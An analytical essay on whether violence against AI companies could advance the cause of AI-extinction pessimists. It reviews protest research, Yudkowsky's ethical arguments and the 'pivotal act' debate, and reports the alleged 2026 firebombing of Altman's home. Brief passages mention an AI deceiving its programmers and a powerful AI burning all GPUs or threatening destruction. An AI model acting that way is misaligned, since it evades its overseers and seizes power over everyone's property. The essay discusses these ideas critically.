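The violent campaigns in Stephan and Chenoweth's data were major armed rebellions, and the two researchers note that they did not directly compare terrorism with nonviolence. On terrorism, they cite Max Abrahms's *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). Abrahms examined 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved three of their 42 policy objectives, or 7%.

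Abrahms argues that people infer a group's goals from its actions. If a group kills civilians, the public concludes that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever its stated goals, and sees no point in making concessions. Similarly, someone who hears that an opponent of AI has attacked an executive's home may conclude that opponents of AI want to hurt executives, and never learn that most of them want a treaty.

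The 7% figure is limited evidence against violence. Some of these groups had goals that nobody was likely to grant, such as the destruction of a state, and might have failed just as badly with peaceful methods. A list of groups that the United States currently regards as terrorists also tends to omit any that won long ago and now govern.

### Riots, rain and votes

In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), Omar Wasow examined how Black-led protests in the United States from 1960 to 1972 affected voting. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5%. He estimated that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election. Violence by protesters also shifted news coverage and political debate from civil rights to controlling disorder. His work suggests that terrorism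 over AI may make the public more aware of crime rather than of AI risk. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay had suggested that terrorism might help bring about a pause by raising awareness.

Wasow used rainfall to estimate how violent protest affected later votes. *Do protests work?*, a critical review on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the method. Rain keeps people at home, and unexpected rain falls more or less at random, so a researcher can compare later votes in places where it rained on the day with votes where it stayed dry. Without a method like this, nobody can tell whether protests changed people's minds or took place where people already agreed. The review rates Wasow's evidence on violent protest as medium quality, but his evidence on nonviolent protest as low, because he did not use rainfall for that half of the study.

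Other researchers have used weather to study peaceful protests, with mixed reliability. A study of the Tea Party, a conservative movement, found that rain on its day of protest in April 2009 lowered the later Republican vote by about one percentage point. Rain on nearly all of 627 other dates had a smaller effect, as one would expect if the protests made the difference. A study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests failed a similar check, because rain in six of nine comparison periods also appeared to affect the election.

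The review left out the Black Lives Matter study and pooled results for the Tea Party, the 2017 Women's March and the first Earth Day. On average, these peaceful protests gained about 1.6 percentage points in votes or public support. Adding Wasow's results on riots lowered the average to 1.1 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. These results fit better with the idea that peaceful protest helps and violent protest hurts than with the idea that all protest helps. But only one study in this calculation provides evidence on violence. The review's author had donated to PauseAI US and admits to hoping that protests work.

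Riots do not always backfire at the polls. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands compared votes on local policies before and after the 1992 Los Angeles riot and found that the riot caused a marked liberal shift, probably by increasing turnout among Black and white voters. Onursal, Hobbs and Wright (2023), in *Violence, What is It Good for?*, acknowledge that most research has found violent protest ineffective, but point to a growing number of studies with contrary findings. They argue that repeated waves of rioting can succeed by exhausting a government's resources and its will to resist. Because this depends on crowds returning again and again, it is no reason to expect a lone attacker to succeed.

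### Experiments on sympathy

Psychologists have run experiments to test whether violence reduces support for a movement. In a typical experiment, participants read about a real or invented movement that uses either violent or nonviolent methods, then say how much they support it. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 results from this kind of research, covering 4,598 people, in a meta-analysis and found that nonviolence had a positive effect on support (d = 0.25). Here d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the usual spread of answers within a group. At 0.25, the average person who read about a nonviolent movement reported more support than about 60% of those who read about a violent one.

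This difference could arise because nonviolence attracts people or because violence repels them. Many of the experiments can't distinguish the two, since they lack a control group that reads about neither. Where Orazani and colleagues could separate them, violence had an effect on support of only d = −0.04. The 95% confidence interval, −0.19 to 0.12, includes a modest loss, no change and a small gain. This suggests that a violent movement mainly misses out on sympathy it could have won by being peaceful. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that violent factions lose sympathy.

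The definition of nonviolence in this research is close to Stop AI's. Orazani and colleagues counted road-blocking and peaceful occupations of buildings as nonviolent because the protesters do not intend to physically harm opponents or their property. The results therefore don't support PauseAI's stricter rule against all lawbreaking.

Reading an article in a laboratory is also very different from following weeks of news about a firebombing. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that such experiments miss what happens next, when a successful violent organization may frighten people out of calling it violent or turn their anger against its opponents. That could happen where a group is strong enough to intimidate a whole society, but nobody worried about AI leads such a group.

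### Whether a radical wing helps the moderates

Attackers who discredit themselves might still help or harm the peaceful people who share their cause, which researchers call the radical flank effect. Moderates may look more reasonable beside extremists, or the public may blame moderates for what extremists do. A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* thought a movement could mostly solve the problem of lost sympathy by having a large official wing that disavows violence.

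In a 2024 paper described in Kane's *Replication of The Radical Flank* (2025), Dasch and colleagues found that a radical wing can raise support for moderates and lower it for radicals. Their participants read invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. In Britain, 485 people read about a campaign against cuts to a university's sustainable catering, and in the United States, 455 read about opponents of fracking. The main effect of adding a violent group was moderate in Britain (d = 0.50) and small in the United States (d = 0.16).

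Studies of real campaigns are less encouraging. Chenoweth and Schock (2017) list four ways in which radicals can hurt moderates: they can provoke repression of everyone, put people off joining, discredit all opponents of the government and alienate outside supporters. Chenoweth and Schock compared 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns and found no overall benefit from a simultaneous armed struggle. Armed struggles were associated with lower participation, which was associated with failure. In a few cases, including the later campaign against apartheid in South Africa, violence seems to have had both good and bad effects. Abbs and Gleditsch (2020) found that nonviolent campaigns are more likely to collapse when there is more rioting around them.

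Participants in the experiments learn from a short article which group was violent and which was not. In public disputes over AI, opponents have a strong incentive to blur that distinction, and a group that has condemned an attack may still be held responsible for it. The historical campaigns therefore seem a better guide than the experiments, although most of those campaigns opposed governments much more repressive than the U.S. government.

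### Polls and online comments in 2026

Fortune (2026) reported that after the April 2026 attack on Altman's home, comments on Instagram and TikTok mostly favored the attacker, with remarks such as "He's not scared enough." Older commentators mostly expressed sympathy for Altman. The comments don't show how many Americans approved of the attack, because people who comment on such posts are self-selected and may not mean much by their approval.

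Pollsters have mostly asked about political violence in general rather than attacks on AI executives. In YouGov's *Political Violence and Free Speech*, a survey taken 27–30 April 2026, 5% of respondents said politicians are sometimes justified in calling for violence against their enemies, and 84% said they never are.

Other survey questions produce much higher figures. In the September 2026 paper *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, Pear analyzed a 2022 survey of 8,620 American adults. About a quarter of Democrats, and between 35% and 50% of Republicans, thought violence was usually or always justified to advance at least one of 17 political objectives. But fewer than 3% of all respondents said they were themselves very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes.

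Researchers at Ohio State University repeated a yes-or-no question from earlier polls about whether citizens are ever justified in resorting to violence for political ends, then had an AI interviewer ask respondents to explain their answers. Support dropped sharply once people had clarified what they meant. When asked directly about recent attacks in the United States, only about 3% expressed support. Online polls can also attract people who give bogus answers. Three percent of American adults is several million people, but hardly any of them will ever attack anyone.

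There is no sign that the firebombing made Americans less worried about AI. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac poll, published shortly before the attack, in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than a year earlier. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. These polls can't isolate the effect of the attack, since AI advanced a great deal between them. They also measure worry about AI rather than trust in the people campaigning against it. Still, they don't support the prediction that a single attack would turn the public against the whole cause.

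### What the statistics may miss

A movement's circumstances can affect both its choice of methods and its chance of success. People may take up arms because peaceful methods have already failed or because their government is unusually brutal, and in either case they would probably lose whatever methods they used. Peaceful campaigns may form where a government is already weak and most people want it gone. Some of the gap between the 53% and 26% success rates probably reflects these differences rather than the methods themselves.

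Researchers may also prefer to find that violence fails. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that "Nobody wants to write the 'violent protests work' paper", and that no reviewer would want to approve it. This is too strong, since Enos, Kaufman and Sands published something close to that paper in a leading journal. But even mild reluctance would bias the literature, and people in power have an interest in telling their opponents that violence doesn't work.

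The same commenter argued that successful movements hide or excuse their violence once they write the history books, so mostly the failures are counted as violent. The commenter cited the American and Russian revolutions, in which violence put its leaders in power. But both are too famous to have been hidden, and Stephan and Chenoweth's data include many armed victories. The commenter also cited the Weather Underground, an American group that planted bombs in the 1970s and some of whose members later got desirable university jobs. Another reader answered that the question is whether the bombs advanced the group's aims, not its members' careers. The revolution the group wanted did not happen.

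Yudkowsky's qualifier about functioning police excludes some of these cases. A reader pointed out that it rules out early modern revolutions and Russia in 1917, and added that most recent civil wars began when governments fired on peaceful protesters. The qualifier makes his claim easier to defend but makes the worldwide data less relevant. Only the American studies of protests and elections, and some of the experiments, match the conditions he has in mind.

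The research also covers action on a larger scale than one man throwing a firebomb at a house. Stephan and Chenoweth studied organized campaigns, some involving millions of people, and Wasow studied crowds. The research on terrorist groups is closer, but even those groups had members, money and years to press their demands. The argument that AI companies would replace anyone they lost depends on how the industry works, so statistics about mass movements can't directly support it.

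### How much confidence is reasonable

One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay had reviewed the research on protests a few months earlier. The reviewer was 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but gave only a 40% chance that violent protests backfire. If backfiring counts as not working, this implies a 20% chance that violent protests help, a 40% chance that they make no difference and a 40% chance that they do harm.

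Another participant was surprised that anyone could be so sure on such poor data. The reviewer replied that 80 or 90% confidence is enough to act on but isn't high for a scientific question, where good data can justify 99% or more. The reviewer calculated that even a single flawless study that barely reached statistical significance should move someone from 50% to about 80%. Few of these studies are flawless, so 80% may be somewhat too high. The reviewer knew of no good direct evidence on whether a movement that mixes violent and peaceful protest does worse than an entirely peaceful one, and could only guess that it does.

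Yudkowsky's claim that nonviolent movements succeed more often is a fair summary of the research, though the research doesn't prove that nonviolence caused all of the difference. His claim that violent factions fail because they lose sympathy is plausible but poorly established, and Mowshowitz's "Nothing hurts your cause more" goes well beyond the data. But the pessimists' case doesn't require certainty that violence will backfire. By the reviewer's figures, violent protest is twice as likely to harm a cause as to help it, and the 20% chance of helping comes from research on crowds.

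## The moral argument and the charge of insincerity

Someone who thinks everybody is about to die might be tempted by violence even if it had only a 20% chance of helping. To rule violence out, the pessimists need a reason that doesn't depend on the odds. Yudkowsky offered one in October 2008, before OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind existed, in two essays on why people should keep moral rules even when breaking them seems to do more good.

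### Rules for a biased brain

Yudkowsky is a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he asks what a consequentialist should do if his own judgment of results is biased. He suspects that evolution produced such a bias because some of our ancestors overthrew corrupt leaders, sincerely believing themselves to be better people, then used the power for themselves and had more children. Their descendants inherited both the sincerity and the tendency to become corrupt. A person's belief that seizing power would help the tribe is therefore poor evidence that it would. Yudkowsky calls this running on "corrupted hardware".

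His remedy is a rule that forbids both the tempting act and its usual excuse: "do not murder even for the good of the tribe." He deliberately doesn't limit the rule to murders that only *seem* to help the tribe, because a would-be murderer would answer that his really does help.

Philosophers often test such rules with a case in which pushing one innocent person in front of a train is certain to save five others. Yudkowsky imagines replying that no human being can have that certainty, so the question applies only to some other kind of mind. He calls this reply a dodge, because circumstances can force such choices on people. He keeps the prohibitions that let people live together in peace, but doesn't think they are right in themselves. In his view, an AI with well-calibrated judgment and no tendency to be corrupted by power might be right to push the one person.

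The argument is about false alarms. Suppose a thousand people consider killing somebody for the greater good. One of them correctly concludes that the killing would do good, but fifty others wrongly conclude the same about theirs because of bias. Anyone who is convinced has a 1-in-51 chance of being right, or about 2%. Feeling very sure doesn't improve the odds if the fifty who are wrong feel just as sure.

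This reasoning is harder to sustain when the threat is extinction. A 2% chance of saving eight billion people is worth 160 million lives in expectation, so someone who only corrected for bias and recalculated would still attack. But that calculation omits the harm that mistaken attackers do to everyone else's chances of survival. At those odds, one attacker in fifty succeeds on average, and if each of the fifty raises the risk of extinction by a fiftieth as much as the one success lowers it, the gain disappears. Attacks on AI companies could easily raise the risk that much, for example by setting back a treaty.

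### Ethical injunctions and their limits

Six days later, in *Ethical Injunctions*, Yudkowsky described such rules as protection against one's own cleverness. One of his examples is the rule never to murder an innocent person who has helped you, because you are far more likely to be mistaken than to have found a case where the murder is right.

Yudkowsky gave a second reason for such rules, which fits attacks on AI companies better. Someone who throws a firebomb is more likely to go to prison than to gain power, so an evolved appetite for power may not explain his mistake. But some acts, which Yudkowsky calls black-swan bets, occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. People can learn from history to avoid a whole class of such acts, even if nobody can say what would go wrong this time.

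Yudkowsky argues that even a careful person can't safely include bias and unforeseen disasters in the calculation and then do whatever still comes out best, because the same brain would be doing the new calculation. He compares this person to an unfinished AI that has decided to deceive its programmers, who would want it to shut down automatically rather than first work out whether shutting down was wise. He also notices that people who think they have outgrown their ethics always want looser rules rather than stricter ones.

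A critic could ask why, if people can't trust their reasoning about murder, Yudkowsky should trust his own about extinction or about risking nuclear war. Part of the answer is that a treaty's supporters have to convince many people, who don't all share his biases, before anyone acts on it, whereas an attacker needs to convince only himself. But presidents and generals have the same fallible human minds, and more power to corrupt them. The argument favors decisions that many people can check, which governments make only when they are working well.

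Yudkowsky's rules also have limits, which he illustrates with an example from the Second World War. In 1944, Knut Haukelid and three other Norwegians sabotaged a ferry, the *Hydro*, to stop a shipment of heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. A watchman found them on board and let them stay because they told him they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid considered warning him, decided this might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. Eighteen people died in the sinking. Yudkowsky thinks Germany very likely wouldn't have built a bomb anyway, but he writes of the sabotage, "I can't say a word against it." He also doubts he could endorse an injunction that held in every possible situation.

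The saboteurs killed civilians to stop a dangerous technology, which is about as close as any historical case comes to the attacks on AI companies that the pessimists reject. Haukelid was working with the British and Norway's government in exile against a country that had invaded his own, so he had something like a state's authority. But the passengers had no warning, and in 2008 Yudkowsky didn't mention authority or offer any other principle that would distinguish Haukelid from someone who sabotages a datacenter. His later writing gives two reasons to distinguish them: a private saboteur has no lawful authority, and damaging one datacenter among many achieves nothing.

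### Arguments and bullets

Yudkowsky had already laid down a rule that he said had no exceptions. In *Uncritical Supercriticality*, a December 2007 essay about people who assume that any argument against their favorite idea must be wrong, he wrote, "Bad argument gets counterargument. Does not get bullet." The blogger Scott Alexander later extended the rule to every way of silencing people, including getting them fired and publishing their home addresses.

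The rule against answering arguments with violence forbids attacking Altman for his opinions, but his company also builds AI. The rule doesn't cover someone who attacks an executive to stop that work, so the pessimists need their other rules to condemn the attack.

### The 2012 policy

In December 2012, a LessWrong user posted something that, by another user's account, openly advocated violence against specific people. Yudkowsky responded with a new policy that let moderators delete any post or comment that advocated or "asked about" violence against identifiable real people or groups, though not against aliens or hypothetical people in trolley problems. He argued that talking about such violence makes it more likely and makes the site look bad, and that many message boards had similar rules without harm. Moderators could also delete talk of breaking other laws that the authorities enforce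 against middle-class people, such as the law against kidnapping.

He asked readers to point out consequences he had missed, and they found many. The policy could cover communists who favor revolution, and two centuries earlier it could have covered people who planned to free slaves. If moderators deleted some posts, they might seem to endorse the ones they left up. Having such a rule might also give the impression that the site's members kept advocating violence.

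The most serious complaint was about Yudkowsky's reasons for rejecting violence. One user objected that he and his colleagues usually seemed to argue only that violence was bad publicity and that, even if it were a good idea, nobody should say so in public. Yudkowsky had given grounds for this objection by writing that even if a proposed crime "were in fact good", discussing it online would do more harm than good. Another reader warned that such statements would be easy to quote out of context.

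The complaint was only partly fair. Making violence more likely is a worse result than bad publicity, and Yudkowsky didn't need to repeat his moral reasons in a rule for moderators because he had published them four years earlier. But someone who thinks nobody should publicly endorse even a good crime will publicly condemn all crimes, including any he privately favors. After Yudkowsky took this position, his condemnations alone could not prove what he thought.

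### Cowards, liars and hypocrites

The taunts that Mowshowitz collected after the attack on Altman's home were much cruder. One user wrote that trying to hurt Altman was either completely insane or totally sensible, and told the pessimists to pick one. Another said that nobody could sincerely believe Altman would cause extinction and still oppose killing him. A third said they would rather look like a dangerous radical than "a feckless and insincere grifter". One of Elmore's critics asked why she was writing posts instead of bombing a datacenter if stopping AI was so important.

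Cowardice is the weakest of these accusations. A coward is too frightened to do what he thinks he should, and the pessimists don't think they should attack anyone. They also don't seem especially timid. Kaufmyn went to jail for her protest, and Yudkowsky argued for airstrikes under his own name in TIME.

The charge of inconsistency would apply to far too many people. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that accelerationists expect AI to cure. By the critics' logic, an accelerationist who took this seriously should attack anyone who tries to delay AI. According to Mowshowitz, some accelerationists have made threats on these grounds. Most neither threaten nor attack anyone, and nobody concludes that they don't believe in the cures. Most people who think abortion kills a child likewise condemn attacks on clinics.

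Some critics go further and treat the supposed link to violence as a reason to doubt that AI is dangerous. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky parodies them by proposing that the laws of physics prevent any claim from being true if someone could use it to argue for violence. The parody is fair, because whether a superintelligence would kill people doesn't depend on what frightened people might do to prevent it.

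The accusation of lying is harder to answer, because a liar would condemn violence too. But there is some other evidence of sincerity. Yudkowsky told TIME's readers that he would risk nuclear war, which he would hardly have done if he were tailoring his opinions to please the public. In *Ethical Injunctions*, he described people urging him to lie about the future of AI to win support. He refused, partly because a liar has to keep protecting the lie from every truth that threatens it. Mowshowitz says that everyone he knows of who claims to fear extinction by AI sincerely fears it, and that anyone who alleges bad faith should first have strong evidence.

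Some of the people who accused the pessimists of insincerity were insincere themselves. One user, who had said in 2024 that he lied all the time for fun, assumed that Yudkowsky and his friends loved the attack. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that they definitely hated it.

One user made a better jibe, joking that the pessimists' preferred alternative to attacking AI researchers was to pay them $200 a month for a subscription. It is awkward to pay for a product while warning that its maker may kill everyone. One subscription hardly affects the company, but a pessimist who offers that excuse sounds much like a researcher who says that someone else would do his job if he quit.

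### "It would not work"

Critics also say that because Yudkowsky's main argument against attacks is that they wouldn't work, he must be willing to support one that would.

Arguing that violence would fail doesn't imply a willingness to use it if it would succeed. Someone who says he won't rob a bank because he would be caught may also think robbery is wrong, and have given the reason most likely to persuade his listener. Yudkowsky says he did this when answering the taunts. He writes that he could have replied that the pessimists may be good people with morals, but some readers would find that unconvincing, whereas "It would not work" answers everyone. A young man who is already considering an attack has probably talked himself out of the moral objection, so futility may be the only argument left that could stop him. Yudkowsky tells such readers that the people taunting them are not on their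 side.

The critics' suspicion has some basis, though, because people often lead with the reason that matters most to them. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay also leaves their hypothetical question unanswered. He writes that since no attack could save the world, nobody needs to have "a weird upsetting conversation" about terrible acts that supposedly could. Soares's remark that high stakes don't turn bad strategies into good ones doesn't answer the question either, because it covers only bad strategies.

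Mowshowitz says explicitly that violence would be immoral even if it were effective. He thinks it is crazy to demand this statement from people who have already condemned violence. He compares the critics to someone who asks a partner, "would you still love me if I was a worm?" and is angry at having had to ask. His position rebuts the accusation, but he gives little argument for it. Applied literally, a rule with no exceptions would condemn the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944.

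Yudkowsky can't simply adopt this position, because he doesn't think the prohibition on murder is right in itself. Under his theory, an attack would be justified if somebody could be certain that it would prevent extinction and do no comparable harm, but he thinks people can't be that certain. The accusation is therefore true of his philosophy only in a situation he doesn't expect anyone to face. It is also true of many other people's philosophies, since few would let eight billion people die to avoid one killing. It gives no reason to expect him to support an attack that somebody could carry out.

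### Burning all the GPUs

In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky did discuss a case in which force would work. He argued that it wouldn't be enough for one group to build a powerful AI safely, because another group would soon build one that killed everyone. The first group would have to use its AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. His usual example was "burn all GPUs", using microscopic machines to track down the chips worldwide.

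He denied advocating the burning of all GPUs. He said that such machines would have to operate in very complicated surroundings, which would make the AI controlling them needlessly hard to align. He meant the example only as a mild overestimate of the power a real pivotal act would need. Every pivotal act he knew of was too extreme for the public to accept, so he had picked one he could truthfully disown. He added in parentheses that if nothing less than burning all GPUs would work, it would be the "correct answer" and he could no longer deny advocating it.

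The denial is candid but not very reassuring. His stated objection was that the plan was harder than necessary, not that the chips belonged to other people, who might have broken no law. In an online exchange about the same example, he again gave a technical reason, and added that an AI able to do this could probably destroy other things or credibly threaten to. He evidently thought somebody should carry out some pivotal act, though he didn't say which.

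Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had criticized this way of thinking two months earlier. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he described a plan for one AI company to forcibly shut down all the others by threatening them or sabotaging their data, hardware or public standing. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously thought AI companies should do this. Others joked about similar plans, and he worried that outsiders wouldn't know the difference.

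Critch agreed that AI could cause extinction, and that one careful project wouldn't protect the world if careless ones continued. But he denied that the careful company must therefore destroy the others' hardware. He argued that before the company had an AI powerful enough to do that, it would probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation.

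He also argued that merely intending a pivotal act does harm. Rivals would hear of the plan from departing employees, fear for their property and even their physical safety, and take more risks to win the race. The company would struggle to cooperate with outsiders, and its staff would distrust new colleagues who disagreed with the plan. Once the company had a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use the AI before somebody could stop it.

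Critch doesn't reject the destruction of hardware in every case. He thinks humanity should develop ways to disable it in an emergency, for example if an AI escapes or a country develops one recklessly, but that AI companies should not be the ones planning this. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he suggested that many people and institutions could change humanity's course through separate acts. This would take more coordination than a single pivotal act but might involve less extreme risks.

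A commenter replied that supporters of pivotal acts weren't committing a fallacy but were much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Yudkowsky called Critch's idea of emergency powers for humanity obviously impossible. He suggested that Critch first try something easier, such as getting a ban on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Within a year, Yudkowsky was himself asking governments for a worldwide ban on large training runs. He now agreed with Critch about who should act, but he still expected governments to refuse.

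If a company burned all GPUs, it would be committing sabotage on a larger scale than any saboteur ever has, even if nobody was hurt. Yudkowsky once imagined Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore's government to carry out a pivotal act. The pact would involve a state, but chip owners in other countries would still have no rule they could obey to keep their property. A secret pact of this kind would fail the standard for lawful force that Yudkowsky set in 2026.

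A pivotal act is also hard to reconcile with his 2008 essays, in which he said people should never trust themselves to seize power for the good of the tribe. A small group that could destroy every GPU on Earth would have seized enormous power for that purpose. Even if the AI were incorruptible, biased people would have decided how to use it.

Yudkowsky's discussion of a "pivotal act" doesn't make him a secret supporter of attacks on AI companies. A pivotal act would stop every dangerous project at once, which no one with a firebomb can do, and it would require a safe and extremely powerful AI that he thinks nobody knows how to build. He now wants a treaty to stop those projects instead. But the obstacles he described in 2022 were mostly technical, and he argued that whoever had such an AI would have to use it. Critics who suspect that he cares more about whether force works than whether it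 is legal therefore have real evidence. That suspicion doesn't fit PauseAI, whose rule against all lawbreaking would forbid a pivotal act by a private company even if it saved the world.

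## What the pessimists said and did when threats and attacks came

The pessimists' actions when somebody seems dangerous are better evidence of their sincerity than their public condemnations of violence. In November 2025, members of Stop AI began to fear that Sam Kirchner, one of the group's two founders, would hurt people who work on AI. In April 2026, a man who had joined the online forums of both PauseAI and Stop AI allegedly tried to kill Altman.

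### Kirchner's disappearance

Kirchner, then 27, reportedly suggested during a dispute inside Stop AI that the group abandon nonviolence. According to Goldman, he also allegedly assaulted Matthew Hall, another of the group's leaders. Stop AI announced that it had expelled Kirchner and had told the police it was worried about the safety of AI developers. It also warned the security teams of the big American AI companies, as did at least one other person worried about AI risk.

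On 21 November, callers told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices in San Francisco and murder people, and OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI said publicly that he might be a danger to himself or others, but that it knew of no specific threat. The callers may have heard something the group had not, or may have made his words sound more definite than they were. Kirchner had vanished by then and was still missing in mid-April 2026, so no court had tested these allegations.

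Speaking up hurt Stop AI, because the group had to tell the public that one of its founders had apparently given up on nonviolence. Goldman writes that it lost momentum after he disappeared. But the group also had selfish reasons to speak, since it would probably not have survived if Kirchner had attacked somebody and the public had learned that his colleagues kept quiet. Hall, as the alleged victim of an assault, had reasons of his own. The warnings therefore don't prove that everyone in Stop AI acted on principle, but people who privately hoped for an attack would hardly have warned its likely victims.

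Stop AI also acted as Yudkowsky's distinction between private and lawful force would require. When its members thought one of the group's two founders might be dangerous, they went to the police instead of dealing with him themselves. But the group's public commitment to nonviolence had not been enough to hold him to it.

### The case against Moreno-Gama

Prosecutors say that Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, travelled from Texas to San Francisco to kill Altman. They say he threw a firebomb at Altman's home on 10 April, set an outside gate alight and ran away (Newsday, 2026). Less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, about three miles away, and threatened to burn it down. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt, and by early May officials had not said whether Altman was home at the time.

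Federal prosecutors charged him on 13 April with two crimes, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office press release *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). They are attempted damage and destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to ten. The firearm charge can apply to an unregistered firebomb because the law that the U.S. Department of Justice relies on in the criminal complaint counts incendiary devices as firearms.

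In a case separate from the federal one, California prosecutors brought eight charges against Moreno-Gama, including two of attempted murder, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. The other six include attempted arson and attempted criminal threats. Neither of the federal charges is attempted murder. If convicted in the state case, he faces 19 years to life. He pleaded not guilty on 5 May and denied everything.

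The press release first states as fact that Moreno-Gama threw the firebomb, but later uses "allegedly" and notes that the law presumes him innocent. United States Attorney Craig Missakian said his office would treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

Most of what is publicly known about his motive comes from prosecutors. They say that police found him carrying a document titled "Your Last Warning", in which he argued against AI, called for killing AI companies' chief executives and investors, and listed names and addresses. According to the press release, he also admitted in the document that he had tried to kill Altman, and asked others to join him. In a closing letter, he allegedly wrote that if Altman lived, he should take it as "a sign from the divine to redeem yourself." Newsday reported that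 he also warned in his writings of "impending extinction."

Despite its title, the document can't have warned Altman, because police found it only after the attack. A written demand that reaches the victim too late is very different from the published rules Yudkowsky wants governments to enforce, which people can read in advance.

The defence has been open about his fear of AI. Diamond Ward, his public defender, said he had publicly campaigned for "peaceful measures" against the danger AI poses to people. She blamed his actions on "a mental health crisis and not any desire to harm." At a bail hearing a week after the plea, she told the judge that he was a community college student with a job at a pizzeria and no criminal record, and that he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February. The defence asked for his release or bail of $10,000. The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, answered that he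 had planned the attack for weeks and that it was "frankly luck" nobody was injured or killed.

At a bail hearing, Judge Kenneth Wine ordered that Moreno-Gama stay in jail. Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but found clear and convincing evidence that he was a danger to the public. The ruling did not decide whether he was guilty.

In June, Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that police were considering whether the suspect had had help. They were trying to identify a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend or relative could have made it innocently.

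His lawyers were also seeking mental-health diversion at that point, which would let him receive treatment while the court suspended the state prosecution. By 8 July the court had heard that he had a qualifying diagnosis, but Ward said the defence was no longer pursuing diversion for the time being, ABC7 San Francisco reported. She said he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which a judge decides whether the evidence justifies a trial, not whether he is guilty.

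The prosecution and the defence disagree much more about Moreno-Gama's state of mind than about his opinions. If the defence is right, we can learn little from the attack about how a healthy person reasons from a belief in extinction. If the prosecution is right, he drew the conclusion that critics say every pessimist ought to draw, though he would still be only one of a great many people who hold the belief.

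### What the groups knew about him

Moreno-Gama joined PauseAI's public chat server on Discord about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages there. PauseAI said that none of them "contained explicit calls to violence." On 3 December 2025 he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." A campaigner recruiting for a demonstration might have written the same thing, though it sounds ominous after a firebombing.

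Elmore added that the server belonged to the global organization and that her own group, PauseAI US, organizes through separate channels. She said that Moreno-Gama "didn't get any further in onboarding" and never held an official role. PauseAI US vets its volunteers, but members of the public can join an open server without being vetted. Mowshowitz, who criticizes PauseAI on other grounds, agreed that an organization isn't responsible for everyone who has posted on its server.

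His contact with Stop AI was shorter and more worrying. The group says he joined its public forum several months before the attack, introduced himself, and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" He stopped posting after someone told him firmly that it would.

The ban kept talk of violence off the forum, as Stop AI intended, but it may also have ended the group's only chance to find out why Moreno-Gama was asking about the rules. Stop AI could warn people about Kirchner because its members knew him and had heard what he said. It knew almost nothing about Moreno-Gama, and a newcomer who asks about the rules has not threatened anyone, so the police could probably have done little with a report. Still, a moderator who sees the same question again would have good reason to ask why before ending the conversation.

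### The condemnations compared

The leading pessimists and all three campaign groups responded within days. None of the responses in the table excuses the attack, but their reasons for rejecting it differ.

| Who | When in April 2026 | Words | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | 13 April | "It would not work" | Attacks can't prevent extinction |
| Soares | Days after the attack | "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones" | Violence is a bad strategy |
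| Mowshowitz | Days after the attack | "It would be immoral even if it were effective" | Violence is wrong in itself |
| Stop AI | 14 April | "deeply committed to nonviolence in both actions and statements" | The group's principles |
| PauseAI US | Interview published 15 April | Its position "has always been incredibly clear" | The group prohibits violence and wants democratic change |
| PauseAI | By 15 April | It "is that peaceful path" | The movement offers an alternative to violence |

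The three individuals argue about violence in general, while the groups mostly defend their own records. This is understandable, since reporters were asking the groups about a suspect who had used their forums, and nobody had linked him to MIRI's staff. But a group's record of opposing violence is a weaker argument to a would-be attacker than the claim that an attack will not save anyone. Of the six responses, only Yudkowsky's essay seems to have been written partly for such a reader.

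The leading pessimists, at least, had opposed violence before making these statements. Yudkowsky had been publishing arguments against murder for a good cause since 2008, and he and Soares had cautioned readers of their book against violence seven months before the attack. Critics could say that the later statements all came after an arrest, when everyone had an interest in sounding peaceful, but that timing proves little about the leading pessimists.

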